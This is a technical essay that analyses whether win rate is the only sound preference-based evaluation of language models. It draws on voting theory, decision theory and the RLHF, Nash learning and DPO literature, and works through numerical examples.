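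No weight can exceed N, but the weights can become very uneven. In a test on school mathematics problems, with correct answers in place of preferences, *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* reports that 3,973 logged responses were equivalent to only about 25 equally weighted ones at N = 256. The value was still identified, but the data contained little information about it.

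A model trained by reinforcement learning has no such ceiling on its weights. It may often write a response that the reference model would produce once in a billion samples. The reference model gives almost every text some positive probability, so unlimited comparisons would eventually include that response, but no real dataset will. An evaluator can solve this by collecting new comparisons of the trained model's responses. But training relies on scores for responses that nobody has judged, unless someone keeps adding labels along the way.

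## Must every sound evaluation meet the argument's conditions?

An evaluation can rest entirely on preference data and still break one of Zhang and Ranganath's two conditions. If such an evaluation is sensible, the conditions are a choice rather than a requirement of the data. The page for their paper at ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted it, has no reviews. The counterexamples below come mostly from research on voting, games and leaderboards.

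### A cycle with no best response

The circular judge prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, each with probability 0.9. If the anchor gives the three responses equally often, a model that always gives a has a win rate of (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3 = 0.5. The same is true for b and c, so every model scores 0.5. Changing h would still leave all models tied, because each response has the same three win probabilities.

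A model that always gives response a loses 90% of the time to an opponent that always gives response c. A model that gives each response a third of the time wins exactly half of its comparisons, whatever the opponent does. So a developer who doesn't know which competitors people will compare the model with has a good reason to prefer the even mixture.

We can turn this into a score by taking a model's lowest win rate against any opponent. We only need to check opponents that give a single fixed response, because the win rate against an opponent that randomizes among responses is an average of the win rates against each response.

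| Model | Against always a | Against always b | Against always c | Even anchor | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Half a, half b | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A third each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The worst-case score uses only the preference function. It breaks the mixture rule for models, which would give the even mixture of a, b and c a score of 0.1, the average of their scores. It also ranks the mixture above all three, which no h-win rate against a fixed anchor can do, because any such rate gives the mixture an average of their values.

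Voting theorists have used this idea for a long time. Shah and Micha's lecture notes on voting define the maximin rule, which scores each candidate by its support in its worst pairwise contest. The version that allows mixtures is called a maximal lottery, a distribution over candidates whose worst case is as good as possible. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, trace it to Germain Kreweras and Peter Fishburn, and note that a maximal lottery always exists and wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. *Back to Blackwell* (2026), which is about language-model judges, makes the related point that a worst-case comparison stays well defined when preferences form cycles, as those judges' preferences often do.

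The worst-case score is harder to identify from the data than a win rate against a fixed anchor, because it covers every possible opponent, including ones that nobody has compared with the model. This is manageable for a leaderboard with a fixed list of systems, but if the opponents include all possible text, the data would almost never identify the score.

Another argument for considering the worst case doesn't assume a clever opponent. Suppose each person privately values every response somewhere between 0 and 1, and chooses between responses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in scores equal to η times the difference in value. Many populations could produce the same preference probabilities. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews results on how much average value a rule can lose in the least favourable of these populations.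 When η is large, always giving the response with the highest average win rate can lose a factor of at least about η. A maximal lottery loses at most about half that factor, and no rule can guarantee better from one comparison per person. These results don't show which rule does better for a typical population.

### Can a trained opponent fill the gap?

Zhang and Ranganath can reply that the anchor need not be a fixed, weak opponent. They count Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model against an opponent that is also being trained, as a way of maximising win rate. At any point in training, the opponent is a specific distribution, and the model's score against it is an ordinary win rate.

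This explains how win rates can lead a developer to the even mixture, but it doesn't supply an evaluation that prefers it. In the cycle, the equilibrium of such a game has both players giving a, b and c equally often. If the evaluator then uses the trained opponent as the anchor, every model scores 0.5 again, including the one that always gives a. To expose that model, the evaluator needs an opponent that always gives c, and to expose a model that always gives b, it needs one that always gives a. Each result is a win rate, but the results don't share an anchor, and together they break the mixture rule.

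Researchers who study Nash learning use a measure of this second kind. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, describe the duality gap, which is the highest win rate any opponent gets against the model minus the lowest win rate the model gets against any opponent. Without the KL penalty, the gap is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for a model that always gives a and zero for the even mixture. They also point out that training against a fixed opponent, as Azar and colleagues proposed, gives no guarantee against stronger ones.

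A narrower and better defence is that Proposition 3.3 covers only evaluations relative to an anchor chosen in advance. Definition 3.2 takes the anchor as given, independently of the model, and a worst-case score doesn't compare models with a given anchor. The proposition could therefore be right about every evaluation it covers, but the phrase "the only evaluation" would need to be limited to those evaluations.

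### Credit for variety

Under the mixture rule, a model that mixes several responses can never score higher than the best of those responses, so variety alone does not raise its score.

Variety can matter even when the judge is perfectly consistent. In the original three-response example, the starting model and a model that always gives response b both have a win rate of 0.500 against the starting model. If an application uses best-of-2 sampling with a reliable scorer, its win rate with the starting model rises to 0.556, because the second draw is another chance to get response a. With the other model it stays at 0.500, because both draws are b. A developer choosing a model for this application should therefore prefer the starting model, even though the two models' plain win rates are equal.

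This evaluation needs only preference data, but it isn't linear in the underlying model. The mixture rule would assign the starting model only 0.500, the weighted average of the values for models that always give a, b or c.

Someone defending the rule would say the evaluator should test the whole application. The application also produces one answer at a time, so it has an ordinary win rate that meets both conditions. The conditions therefore apply to whatever finally produces the answer, but they don't determine how a developer should rank components.

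A harder case is variety across many users. Halpern and colleagues describe "preference collapse", in which training pushes a model towards a few high-scoring responses, amplifying majority views and reducing diversity. If a million students ask for an essay topic and all get the same excellent one, the sameness won't lower an average over single answers, because each judge saw only two topics and had no way to object to it.

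### The independence axiom

Decision theorists have argued about a very similar rule for decades. Under the independence axiom in the theory of choice under risk associated with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, if you like gamble L at least as much as gamble M, you should also like a coin toss between L and a third gamble N at least as much as a coin toss between M and N. Combined with axioms requiring complete, transitive and continuous preferences, this implies that you rank gambles by their expected utility, which is the average of some utility over their outcomes. A model is a gamble over responses, and an h-win rate is an expected utility in which the utility of a response is its own h-win rate against the anchor.

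The mixture rule is somewhat stronger than independence, because it restricts the scores as well as the ranking. The square of the win rate orders models as the win rate does, so it satisfies independence, but it breaks the mixture rule. That doesn't matter to an evaluator who only wants a ranking. The worst-case score, however, breaks both conditions. It gives "always a" and "always b" the same value, 0.1, so independence would require a coin toss between them to be no better than either, but the coin toss scores 0.3.

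The usual argument for independence is that once the coin has landed, only one of the gambles is real, so what would have happened on the other side shouldn't make the actual outcome better or worse. People who violate the axiom may also make a plan and then want to abandon it halfway through, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

The best-known evidence against the independence axiom, at least as a description of people, comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that an 89% chance of $1 million has been replaced with an 89% chance of nothing in both options, so this pair of preferences violates independence.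 Defenders of the axiom usually treat this as a mistake that people should correct on reflection.

An example from the economist Mark Machina is harder to dismiss as a mistake. A mother has two children and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving it directly to either one. The toss is fair, and fairness isn't a property of either outcome by itself. Defenders of the axiom answer that the outcomes are under-described, and that "the child gets it after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "the child gets it". This saves the axiom, but the same answer doesn't work for the mixture rule, because a preference record contains the response and not the process that chose it.

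The case for independence carries over well to one person asking one question, because that person receives one response and the others the model might have given make no difference to them. The case is weaker for a model that answers millions of people, because the different possible responses are then actually given, and their variety is part of the outcome. For adaptive opponents, von Neumann and Morgenstern's own theory of games recommends mixed strategies. This doesn't contradict independence, because the payoff against any fixed opponent is linear in the mixture, and mixing helps only by leaving the opponent nothing to exploit.

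### Averaging over prompts and opponents

The mixture rule for prompts excludes judging a model by the group of users it serves worst. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with three models and two languages. English speakers prefer Model 1 to Model 2, Model 2 to Model 3, and Model 1 to Model 3, each with probability 0.8. Spanish speakers have the same preferences, except that they prefer Model 3 to Model 1, also with probability 0.8.

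A small change in the share of votes from English speakers can greatly change the maximal lottery on the pooled votes. At 49%, the lottery gives Models 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of about 49.5%, 1% and 49.5%. At 51%, it always chooses Model 1, although Spanish speakers prefer Model 3 to it four times in five. Khalaf and colleagues propose choosing the mixture whose lowest win rate across all groups and opponents is highest. Using Model 1 two-thirds of the time and Model 2 one-third keeps the win rate at 0.4 or above in both languages, compared with 0.2 for Model 1 alone.

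They applied this to LMArena, a website where people vote between chatbots' answers, and grouped the votes by the language of the prompt. On the pooled votes, the maximal lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro. A lottery that protected the worst-served group spread its choices over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On votes not used in the calculation, this kind of protection raised the worst-served group's win rate and modestly lowered the best-served groups'. Grouping by language needs only the usual records, since they include the prompt, but grouping people by ethnicity, as they did with a second dataset, needs extra information.

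Zhang and Ranganath's framework lets the evaluator report a separate win rate for each language, which is better practice for many purposes. But choosing one model for everyone still requires combining them somehow. The mixture rule requires an average, and preference data can't show that an average is fairer than a minimum.

The mixture rule for anchors has a different problem, which is that entering copies of one system can change the scores of others. Suppose three systems that always give a, b and c respectively enter a leaderboard with the circular judge, and each entrant's score is its win rate against an even mix of all entrants. All three score 0.5. If someone enters two more copies of b, the mix becomes 20% a, 60% b and 20% c. Now a scores 0.66, b scores 0.50 and c scores 0.34. The developer of a could therefore reach the top by submitting copies of b. In a maximal lottery, b and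 its copies would only split b's one-third probability.

The evaluator can prevent this by merging the copies before computing anything, which the framework allows because the evaluator chooses the anchor. Exact copies are easy to find, but with near-copies the evaluator must judge when two responses count as the same. Maximal lotteries don't remove that difficulty. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can change them too, however close the resemblance.

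### One function for every prompt

Preference-consistency requires the same h on every prompt, so an evaluator can't use h to count some prompts as more important than others. Suppose half of a model's traffic asks about medicine doses and half asks for limericks:

| | Doses | Limericks | Plain win rate | Doses count nine times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
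| Model 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Most people would want the second model. The last column violates preference-consistency, because a preference probability of 0.7 adds more to the score on a dose question than on a limerick.

This objection has a nearly complete answer. Definition 3.1 lets the experimenter choose the distribution of prompts, and on a test set with 90% dose questions, the plain win rates are exactly the figures in the last column. They no longer describe the model's real traffic, but the evaluation is grounded. Others can also see the judgment about importance in the choice of test set and dispute it.

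Reweighting prompts can't change the shape of h from one prompt to another, though. An evaluator might want the logarithm for dose questions, so that near-certain losses count heavily, and the plain probability for limericks. Suppose also that the model loses twice on the same prompt, once to a slightly clearer answer and once because it recommended a fatal dose. If the judge prefers the opponent's response with probability 0.9 in both cases, every h assigns both losses the same value, and reweighting prompts can't separate them.

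### Counting majorities

Preference-consistency also requires h to be strictly increasing. This excludes the Copeland score, which Shah and Micha define as the number of alternatives a candidate beats in pairwise elections. Divided by the number of opponents, the score is an average of h(P), where h is a step function equal to 0 when P is below ½, ½ when P is ½, and 1 when P is above ½. The score passes all three mixture tests. Azar and colleagues' general objective would allow it, since their function may have flat stretches.

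The choice between Copeland and plain win rate can decide which response comes first. Suppose 55% of people rank three responses a, b, c, another 40% rank them b, c, a, and the remaining 5% rank them c, b, a. Then a beats b and c with probability 0.55 each, and b beats c with probability 0.95. Against an even mix of the three, with a response counting half when it meets itself, the scores are:

| Response | Plain win rate | Copeland | Worst case |
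|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.533 | 0.833 | 0.50 |
| b | 0.633 | 0.500 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.05 |

A majority of people think a is the best response, so it beats each rival head to head, but b has the highest win rate. Voting theorists call a candidate that beats every rival head to head the Condorcet winner. Copeland's rule always chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one, but the Borda count, which corresponds to the plain win rate, doesn't always do so. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, and a is polarising, as 45% of people rank it last. Some readers will think b is the better choice for that reason, and the preference data can't establish whether they are right.

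Zhang and Ranganath justify preference-consistency by saying that a model giving only dispreferred responses shouldn't get a high value. That reason doesn't rule out Copeland, whose step at one half would give such a model a score of zero. Defending strictness requires a further argument, such as that 0.51 and 0.99 are different amounts of support and an evaluation shouldn't discard the difference. There is also a practical argument that if the true probability is 0.51, 100 comparisons will show fewer than 50 wins more than a third of the time, and under Copeland each such error completely flips the result of that contest.

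On the other hand, someone may regard the difference between 0.51 and 0.99 as noise in the judging, as developers often do. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent training efforts replace several people's labels with the majority label, which turns the usual Bradley–Terry fit into a version of Copeland's rule.

Requiring h to be strictly increasing excludes very little. The function h(p) = 1/(1 + e^(−200(p − 0.5))) meets this condition, yet it maps 0.55 to 0.99995 and 0.45 to 0.00005. Using it would reproduce the Copeland column in the table above to three decimal places.

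### Other rules that use only pairwise preferences

Copeland and Borda are two of many voting rules that need only pairwise preferences. Endriss (2024), in *Voting Rules*, describes Fishburn's 1977 classification of voting rules by the information they need. C1 rules, such as Copeland's, need only the winner of each pairwise contest. C2 rules, such as Borda, Kemeny's rule and Ranked Pairs, also need the size of each majority. C3 rules, such as the single transferable vote, need more than pairwise information. Halpern and colleagues point out that most of the alignment methods they survey use only the pairwise preference probabilities, which makes them C2 rules.

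These rules can disagree on the same data. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that agrees with as many pairwise judgments as possible. In the example above, the ranking *a*, *b*, *c* scores 0.55 + 0.55 + 0.95 = 2.05, while *b*, *a*, *c* scores 0.45 + 0.55 + 0.95 = 1.95, so Kemeny's rule ranks *a* first. Ranked Pairs accepts the majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle, and also ranks *a* first. Of the rules tried here, only Borda chooses *b*.

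A defender of Proposition 3.3 could object that voting rules choose a winner or a ranking from a list, while Zhang and Ranganath want a number for a model that produces many responses. This objection applies to Kemeny and Ranked Pairs, but not to Copeland scores, which an evaluator can average over a model's responses, or to the worst-case score, which takes a whole distribution as input.

Voting theorists have long chosen between such rules by listing desirable properties and proving which rules have them, and different lists favour different rules. Khalaf and colleagues do this for their worst-case score over groups. They require a score to match the maximal-lottery score when there is no uncertainty about the preference data. If an analyst is unsure which of two sets of possible preferences is correct, the score must be the lower of the two guarantees. The score must also change continuously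 as the set of possible preferences changes. They prove that only the worst-case score meets all three requirements, and the mixture rule excludes that score.

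## In what sense does RLHF maximise a win rate?

RLHF trains a model to score highly on a reward model, without comparing its outputs to an opponent's. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the reward model has learned the right scores, this amounts to maximising the logit-win rate minus the KL penalty. If Bradley–Terry fails, RLHF is more loosely related to the plain win rate.

### Where the opponent goes

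Let r(y) be the reward model's score for response y. RLHF looks for the model M that maximises

(average of r(y) over M's responses) − β × KL(M, reference model)

As explained earlier, a response's logit-win rate under Bradley–Terry is its score minus the anchor's average score:

E over y₀ of logit P(y beats y₀) = r(y) − E over y₀ of r(y₀)

The last term is the same for every response the model could give, so it doesn't affect which model is best. In the three-response example, response a has a score of 2.603 and the starting model's average score is 0.463, so a's logit-win rate against the starting model is 2.140. A stronger anchor would lower the values of a, b and c by the same amount.

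The anchor therefore makes no difference to RLHF. Zhang and Ranganath point out that this means the developer doesn't have to sample an opponent's responses during training. With other choices of h, the anchor generally does matter.

### The target distribution

There is a formula for the best model under any h-win rate with a KL penalty. For a single prompt, let g(y) be response y's h-win rate against the anchor, and let R(y) be the reference model's probability of giving y. The objective is

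Σ M(y) g(y) − β Σ M(y) log(M(y)/R(y))

Now define a distribution T by

T(y) = R(y) × e^(g(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives g(y) = β log(T(y)/R(y)) + β log Z, and substituting this into the objective leaves

β log Z − β × KL(M, T)

Z doesn't depend on M, and the divergence is zero when M equals T and positive otherwise. So T is the target distribution. Azar and colleagues give the same formula.

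For RLHF we can use r(y) in place of g(y), since a constant added to every score cancels out. With β = 1, we multiply the starting model's probability for each response by e^r(y), which is 13.5 for a, 1.5 for b and 1 for c. The probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 become 1.35, 0.75 and 0.4. Dividing by their sum, 2.5, gives target probabilities of 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16.

### One best model for every win rate

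Without a penalty, the choice of h also stops mattering. Under Bradley–Terry with finite scores, the best models for every h and every anchor are those that give only top-scoring responses (Zhang and Ranganath's Proposition 4.1, mentioned earlier).

Against any opponent, a top-scoring response has a larger score difference than a lower-scoring response does, so it is more likely to win. A strictly increasing h preserves that order, and so does averaging over opponents.

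The argument holds whenever one response does better than the others against every opponent. This condition is weaker than Bradley–Terry, but the circular judge still doesn't meet it. If the judge in the three-response example preferred a to c with probability only 0.7, Bradley–Terry would fail, but a would still do better than b or c against each of the three opponents. Always giving a would therefore be best for every h and anchor.

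### What the penalty changes

With a penalty, the best model depends on h. The table shows targets for the original three-response example, with the starting model as both reference and anchor.

| Function h | β | a | b | c | Divergence from the starting model | Plain win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit (RLHF) | 1 | 0.540 | 0.300 | 0.160 | 0.611 | 0.686 |
| Logarithm | 1 | 0.186 | 0.496 | 0.318 | 0.039 | 0.540 |
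| Identity (plain win rate) | 1 | 0.144 | 0.495 | 0.361 | 0.010 | 0.520 |
| Identity (plain win rate) | 0.1 | 0.863 | 0.104 | 0.033 | 1.615 | 0.818 |
| Logit (RLHF) | 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2.303 | 0.872 |

With β = 1, RLHF reaches a much higher plain win rate than the objective that maximises plain win rate directly, mostly because the two objectives are on different scales. The gap between a and b is 2.197 in Bradley–Terry scores but only 0.372 in plain win rate, so the same β is a far heavier penalty on the plain win rate scale.

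For a fairer comparison, we can lower β for the plain win rate until its target is as far from the starting model as RLHF's. This happens at about β = 0.174, where the target probabilities are 0.537, 0.315 and 0.148. The win rate is then 0.6864, against 0.6862 for RLHF. In this example, the choice of h has very little effect on the win rate once the developer has tuned β.

A model with a higher average Bradley–Terry score can still lose to one with a lower average more often than it wins. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) give an example in which a judge's preferences among three responses fit Bradley–Terry perfectly. The weak, medium and strong responses have scores of 0, log 2 and log 9. Suppose a model must give the weak response exactly twice as often as the strong one. If it always gives the medium response, its average score is 0.693. If it gives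 the weak response two-thirds of the time and the strong one a third of the time, its average is 0.732. RLHF would train the model to give this mixture, but the judge prefers the medium response to the mixture's output with probability 50/99, slightly more than half. Munos and colleagues note that a strong KL penalty on the split between weak and strong could impose nearly the same restriction.

The logit also weakens the penalty when preferences are close to certain. If the judge always prefers one response to another, Bradley–Terry requires an infinite gap between their scores, and Azar and colleagues point out that the target then never gives the loser, however large β is. Small samples can make a preference look certain by chance. A response that beats another with probability 0.8 will win three comparisons out of three about half the time. Plain win rates stay between 0 and 1, so they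 can multiply the odds of one response over another by at most e^(1/β), about 2.7 when β = 1. In practice, reward models usually don't produce infinite scores, partly because developers regularise them.

### When Bradley–Terry is false

The equivalence between RLHF and maximising the logit-win rate assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which can represent only a small fraction of possible preferences. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a preference table for n responses has n(n − 1)/2 free parameters, while the Bradley–Terry model has n − 1. For 100 responses, that is 4,950 against 99. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) describe several ordinary reasons why real data don't fit the model, such as disagreement among annotators or datasets that combine helpfulness and harmlessness labels.

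The fitted scores still mean something in such cases. Suppose the experimenter draws both responses in each comparison independently from one distribution D, has unlimited data, and lets each response have any score. Theorem 1 in Halpern and colleagues says that the best-fitting scores then rank responses by their plain win rate against D. The proof has two steps:

1. As noted earlier, the best-fitting scores get each response's total wins right, because otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. So for any response y that D sometimes produces, the win rate that the scores predict against D equals y's actual win rate against D.
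2. Let f(t) be the win rate that the fitted scores predict, against D, for a response with score t. This function is strictly increasing, because a higher score raises the predicted chance of beating every opponent. By step 1, y's actual win rate is f(r(y)), so a response has a higher score exactly when it has a higher win rate.

Siththaranjan and colleagues earlier proved a version for RLHF when all pairs are equally likely and the fit includes a small penalty on large scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 1 to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

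The theorem implies that RLHF can fail to maximise the judge's actual logit-win rate. Suppose a judge prefers a to b with probability 0.6, b to c with probability 0.9, and a to c with probability 0.75, and D gives the three responses equally often.

| Response | Plain win rate | Logit-win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.617 | 0.50 | 1.59 |
| b | 0.600 | 0.60 | 1.51 |
| c | 0.283 | −1.10 | 0 |

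RLHF without a penalty always gives *a*, the response with the highest plain win rate. Maximising the judge's logit-win rate would instead give *b*, because the logit puts more weight on *b*'s lopsided wins over *c*.

With a penalty, the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order, and the theorem doesn't determine the sizes. RLHF's target then generally differs from the targets for both the plain and the logit-win rate. But RLHF's target still multiplies a response's probability by a larger factor if its win rate against D is higher. If D is also the reference model, the target's win rate against it is therefore at least 0.5, which is the reference model's win rate against itself.

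### How the ranking can go wrong

That reassurance does not hold when the comparisons come from other models. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, construct a case where this greatly harms the average user. A simpler version shows the effect on win rates. Suppose the comparisons come from strong models that give c 98% of the time, and a and b 1% each. The judge prefers a to b with probability 0.73, but prefers a to c with probability 0.07 and b to c with probability 0.10. Since nearly all comparisons involve c, b has a higher win rate against D than a does, and so gets a higher score.

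We can now use these scores to train a weaker model that can't produce c and initially gives a and b equally often. As the penalty shrinks, RLHF moves this model towards always giving b. Its win rate against its starting point falls from 0.5 towards 0.385, although always giving a would have raised it to 0.615. The reward model correctly learned that b does better than a against c, but that matters little for a model that can't produce c.

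The theorem also requires the experimenter to draw the two responses independently. Gölz and colleagues see no obvious way to extend it to arbitrary pairings, where each response may face a different mix of opponents. Different mixes of opponents misled the experimenter who never compared a with c under the circular judge. Leaderboards have the same problem, and Gölz and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, oversamples new and highly ranked models.

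Real reward models can't adjust each response's score separately, either. Halpern and colleagues review a proof that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, training can score one response below another even though every annotator prefers the first. This happens because misranking that pair improves the fit to other comparisons that carry more weight.

Near-copies can distort the scores here too. Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy, which weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Responses with many close neighbours then count for less, but someone still has to define closeness.

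### Training the opponent too

Nash learning from human feedback doesn't compress preferences into scores. Munos and colleagues, who introduced it, train a preference model that estimates the probability that a person prefers one response to another for a given prompt. Because the model takes both responses as input, it can represent cyclic preferences. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, its estimates also don't depend on how often the experimenter compared each pair, as long as every relevant pair occurs.

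Training is then a game between two models. Each tries to maximise its win rate against the other, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Both players use the same strategy there. The target formula describes it, with the model serving as its own anchor:

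T(y) = R(y) × e^(W(y)/β) / Z

where W(y) is y's plain win rate against T itself. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this as what game theorists call a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better options without always choosing the best one.

In the original three-response example, with β = 0.1, the equilibrium gives response a about 87% of the time, similar to the target for the plain win rate against the starting model. Under the circular judge, if the experimenter compares all pairs equally often, the fitted scores are equal and RLHF leaves the starting model's probabilities at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Nash learning with β = 0.1 instead moves them to 0.296, 0.467 and 0.237, which raises the model's lowest win rate against any opponent from 0.38 to 0.41. A smaller penalty would bring the probabilities closer to equal and the lowest win rate closer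 to 0.5.

Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising against a fixed opponent, because two models that are each updated against the other can circle the equilibrium without reaching it. Some methods solve this by averaging over all past versions of the model, but storing many versions of a large language model takes a lot of storage space. Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, an algorithm in which the opponent at each step is a blend of the current model and the reference model. Each update makes responses that do well against this blend more likely and pulls the model towards the reference.

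They prove that after T steps, the latest model's divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). With β = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 would take about 80,000 steps, though the algorithm may need fewer. The proof assumes that the algorithm can adjust each response's probability separately, so they use an approximation for language models.

Zhang and Ranganath treat Nash learning as one of a family of games that differ in their choice of h. One player's gain is exactly the other's loss when the game uses the plain win rate, but not when it uses the logarithm, because a near-certain loss then lowers a player's payoff much more than a near-certain win raises it. Zhang and Ranganath see no clear reason to prefer the plain win rate.

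### What improvement in the objective guarantees

Zhang and Ranganath define two properties they want in a training objective. Win-rate correspondence means that a model with a higher objective value than another also has a higher h-win rate. Win-rate consistency means that the model with the best objective value has the highest possible h-win rate. Correspondence matters during training, when a developer needs to know whether a change helped, and consistency matters for the model that training would eventually reach.

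An objective that is itself an h-win rate has both properties automatically, but only for that h. A change that raises the logit-win rate can therefore still lower the plain win rate.

With a KL penalty, a model can score higher on the RLHF objective while having a lower plain win rate and a lower logit-win rate. In the original example with β = 1, a model that always gives response a has an average score of 2.603 and a penalty of 2.303, for an objective value of 0.300. RLHF's target has an average score of 1.527 and a penalty of 0.611, for a value of 0.916. Moving from the first model to the second therefore improves the objective, but the plain win rate falls from 0.872 to 0.686 and the logit-win rate from 2.14 to 1.06.

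Zhang and Ranganath therefore offer weaker versions. Under regularised correspondence, an improvement in the objective must come from a higher h-win rate, a smaller divergence from the reference model, or both. This is true of any objective that subtracts a penalty from a win rate, and it rules out only changes that improve neither.

Regularised consistency is more useful. It means that the target has the highest h-win rate of any model that is no further from the reference model than the target is. A model within that distance with a higher h-win rate would have no larger a penalty, so it would have a higher objective value than the target. This is impossible because the target maximises the objective. For RLHF with β = 1, no model within a divergence of 0.611 of the reference model has a logit-win rate above 1.064. As β approaches zero, the limit on distance loosens until the target can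 reach the best response among those the reference model might give.

These guarantees assume that the objective uses the judge's true preferences. In practice, RLHF uses a reward model's estimates of them. In the example with the weaker model, the objective improved while the true win rate fell.

Zhang and Ranganath say Nash learning also has both properties, but correspondence means less when the opponent keeps changing. A change that raises a model's win rate against one opponent can lower it against another, as in the circular judge example.

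## Do DPO and supervised fine-tuning maximise win rate?

Neither DPO nor supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on preferred responses maximises a win rate, so Zhang and Ranganath put both outside the class they call win-rate optimisation. At best, each method approximately maximises one. A perfectly optimised DPO model would match RLHF's target distribution, but during training the DPO loss can improve while the win rate falls. SFT has a different target, and even a model that reaches that target usually has a win rate well below the maximum.

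### How DPO does without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for RLHF's target, T(y) = R(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z, and solve it for the score:

r(y) = β log(T(y)/R(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so the Z term cancels. DPO then replaces T with M, the model in training, and minimises

loss = average over records of −log σ(β log(M(w)/R(w)) − β log(M(l)/R(l)))

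where w is the recorded winner, l is the loser and σ is the logistic function. The value of σ is the probability that M implies for the recorded verdict.

When β = 1, we can find these implied probabilities, expressed as odds, by dividing each response's probability under M by its probability under R and taking the ratio of the two quotients. In the three-response example, RLHF's target gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, and the starting model gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, so the quotients are 5.4, 0.6 and 0.4. The implied odds are therefore 9 to 1 for a over b, 1.5 to 1 for b over c, and 13.5 to 1 for a over c, which are exactly the judge's odds. The average of −log q is lowest when q is the true preference probability, so with unlimited comparisons between the starting model's responses, this target has the lowest DPO loss of any model.

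Even if the Bradley–Terry model fails, DPO has the same target as RLHF with a fully flexible reward model fitted to the same records. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function equals β log(M(y)/R(y)) for some M, up to a constant for each prompt. Fitting M to the labels is therefore the same problem as fitting a reward model, and the result depends in the same way on which pairs the experimenter chooses.

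Each training step on a record raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, though both can fall. The size of the step depends on the probability M gives to the wrong verdict. That probability is 0.5 for every record at the start, when M equals R, and falls to 0.1 once M gives the recorded verdict a probability of 0.9. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

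### Responses missing from the data

DPO normally trains on a fixed set of records, and its loss depends only on the responses in them. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A reference model gives three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The only comparison in the data is between y₁ and y₂, and y₁ wins. If training changes the probabilities to 0.2, 0 and 0.8, the DPO loss is zero, the lowest possible. But the trained model gives y₁ less often than the reference model does, and 80% of the time it gives y₃, which was never compared with another response.

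This model has zero loss, but its win rate against the reference model could be high or low. Suppose the judge always prefers y₁ to y₂. If the judge prefers each of these to y₃ with probability 0.9, the win rate is 0.40. If the judge prefers y₃ to each of them with probability 0.9, the win rate is 0.64.

RLHF can also fail here, because its reward model has to estimate a score for y₃. If the estimate is too high, RLHF's target could be the same bad model. But RLHF calculates its KL penalty on the current model's responses, including y₃. If the reward model scored y₁ and y₃ equally and y₂ far below them, RLHF would divide y₂'s share between the other two in proportion to their original probabilities, giving y₁ 0.375 and y₃ 0.625. DPO's loss is zero for this and every other division that gives y₁ some probability.

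In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this. Any model that RLHF can reach by fitting a reward model to a dataset also minimises the DPO loss on that dataset, but RLHF cannot reach some of the models that minimise the DPO loss. In their counterexample, the reference model never gives the third response, so RLHF's penalty rules that response out completely, but DPO's loss allows it. In a small experiment with eight prompts and eight possible responses, both the reward model and DPO overrated some responses that were missing from the data. DPO raised the probability of some of these from 0.11 to 0.23, while RLHF's penalty kept the overrated responses unlikely.

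The probability of preferred responses also falls in real DPO training. Yin and colleagues trained small code-writing models on 2,500 comparisons and tracked the probabilities of various responses to 500 of the prompts. SFT made the preferred responses more likely, while DPO made them less likely, although the probability of the dispreferred responses fell further. The lost probability went to whatever response was already most likely under the model.

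Yin and colleagues argue that this can be useful when the recorded winner isn't the best possible answer. The fastest known program for a task may not be the fastest that exists, and some of the lost probability might go to a better one. But it can also go to a worse program, and the DPO loss can't distinguish the two cases.

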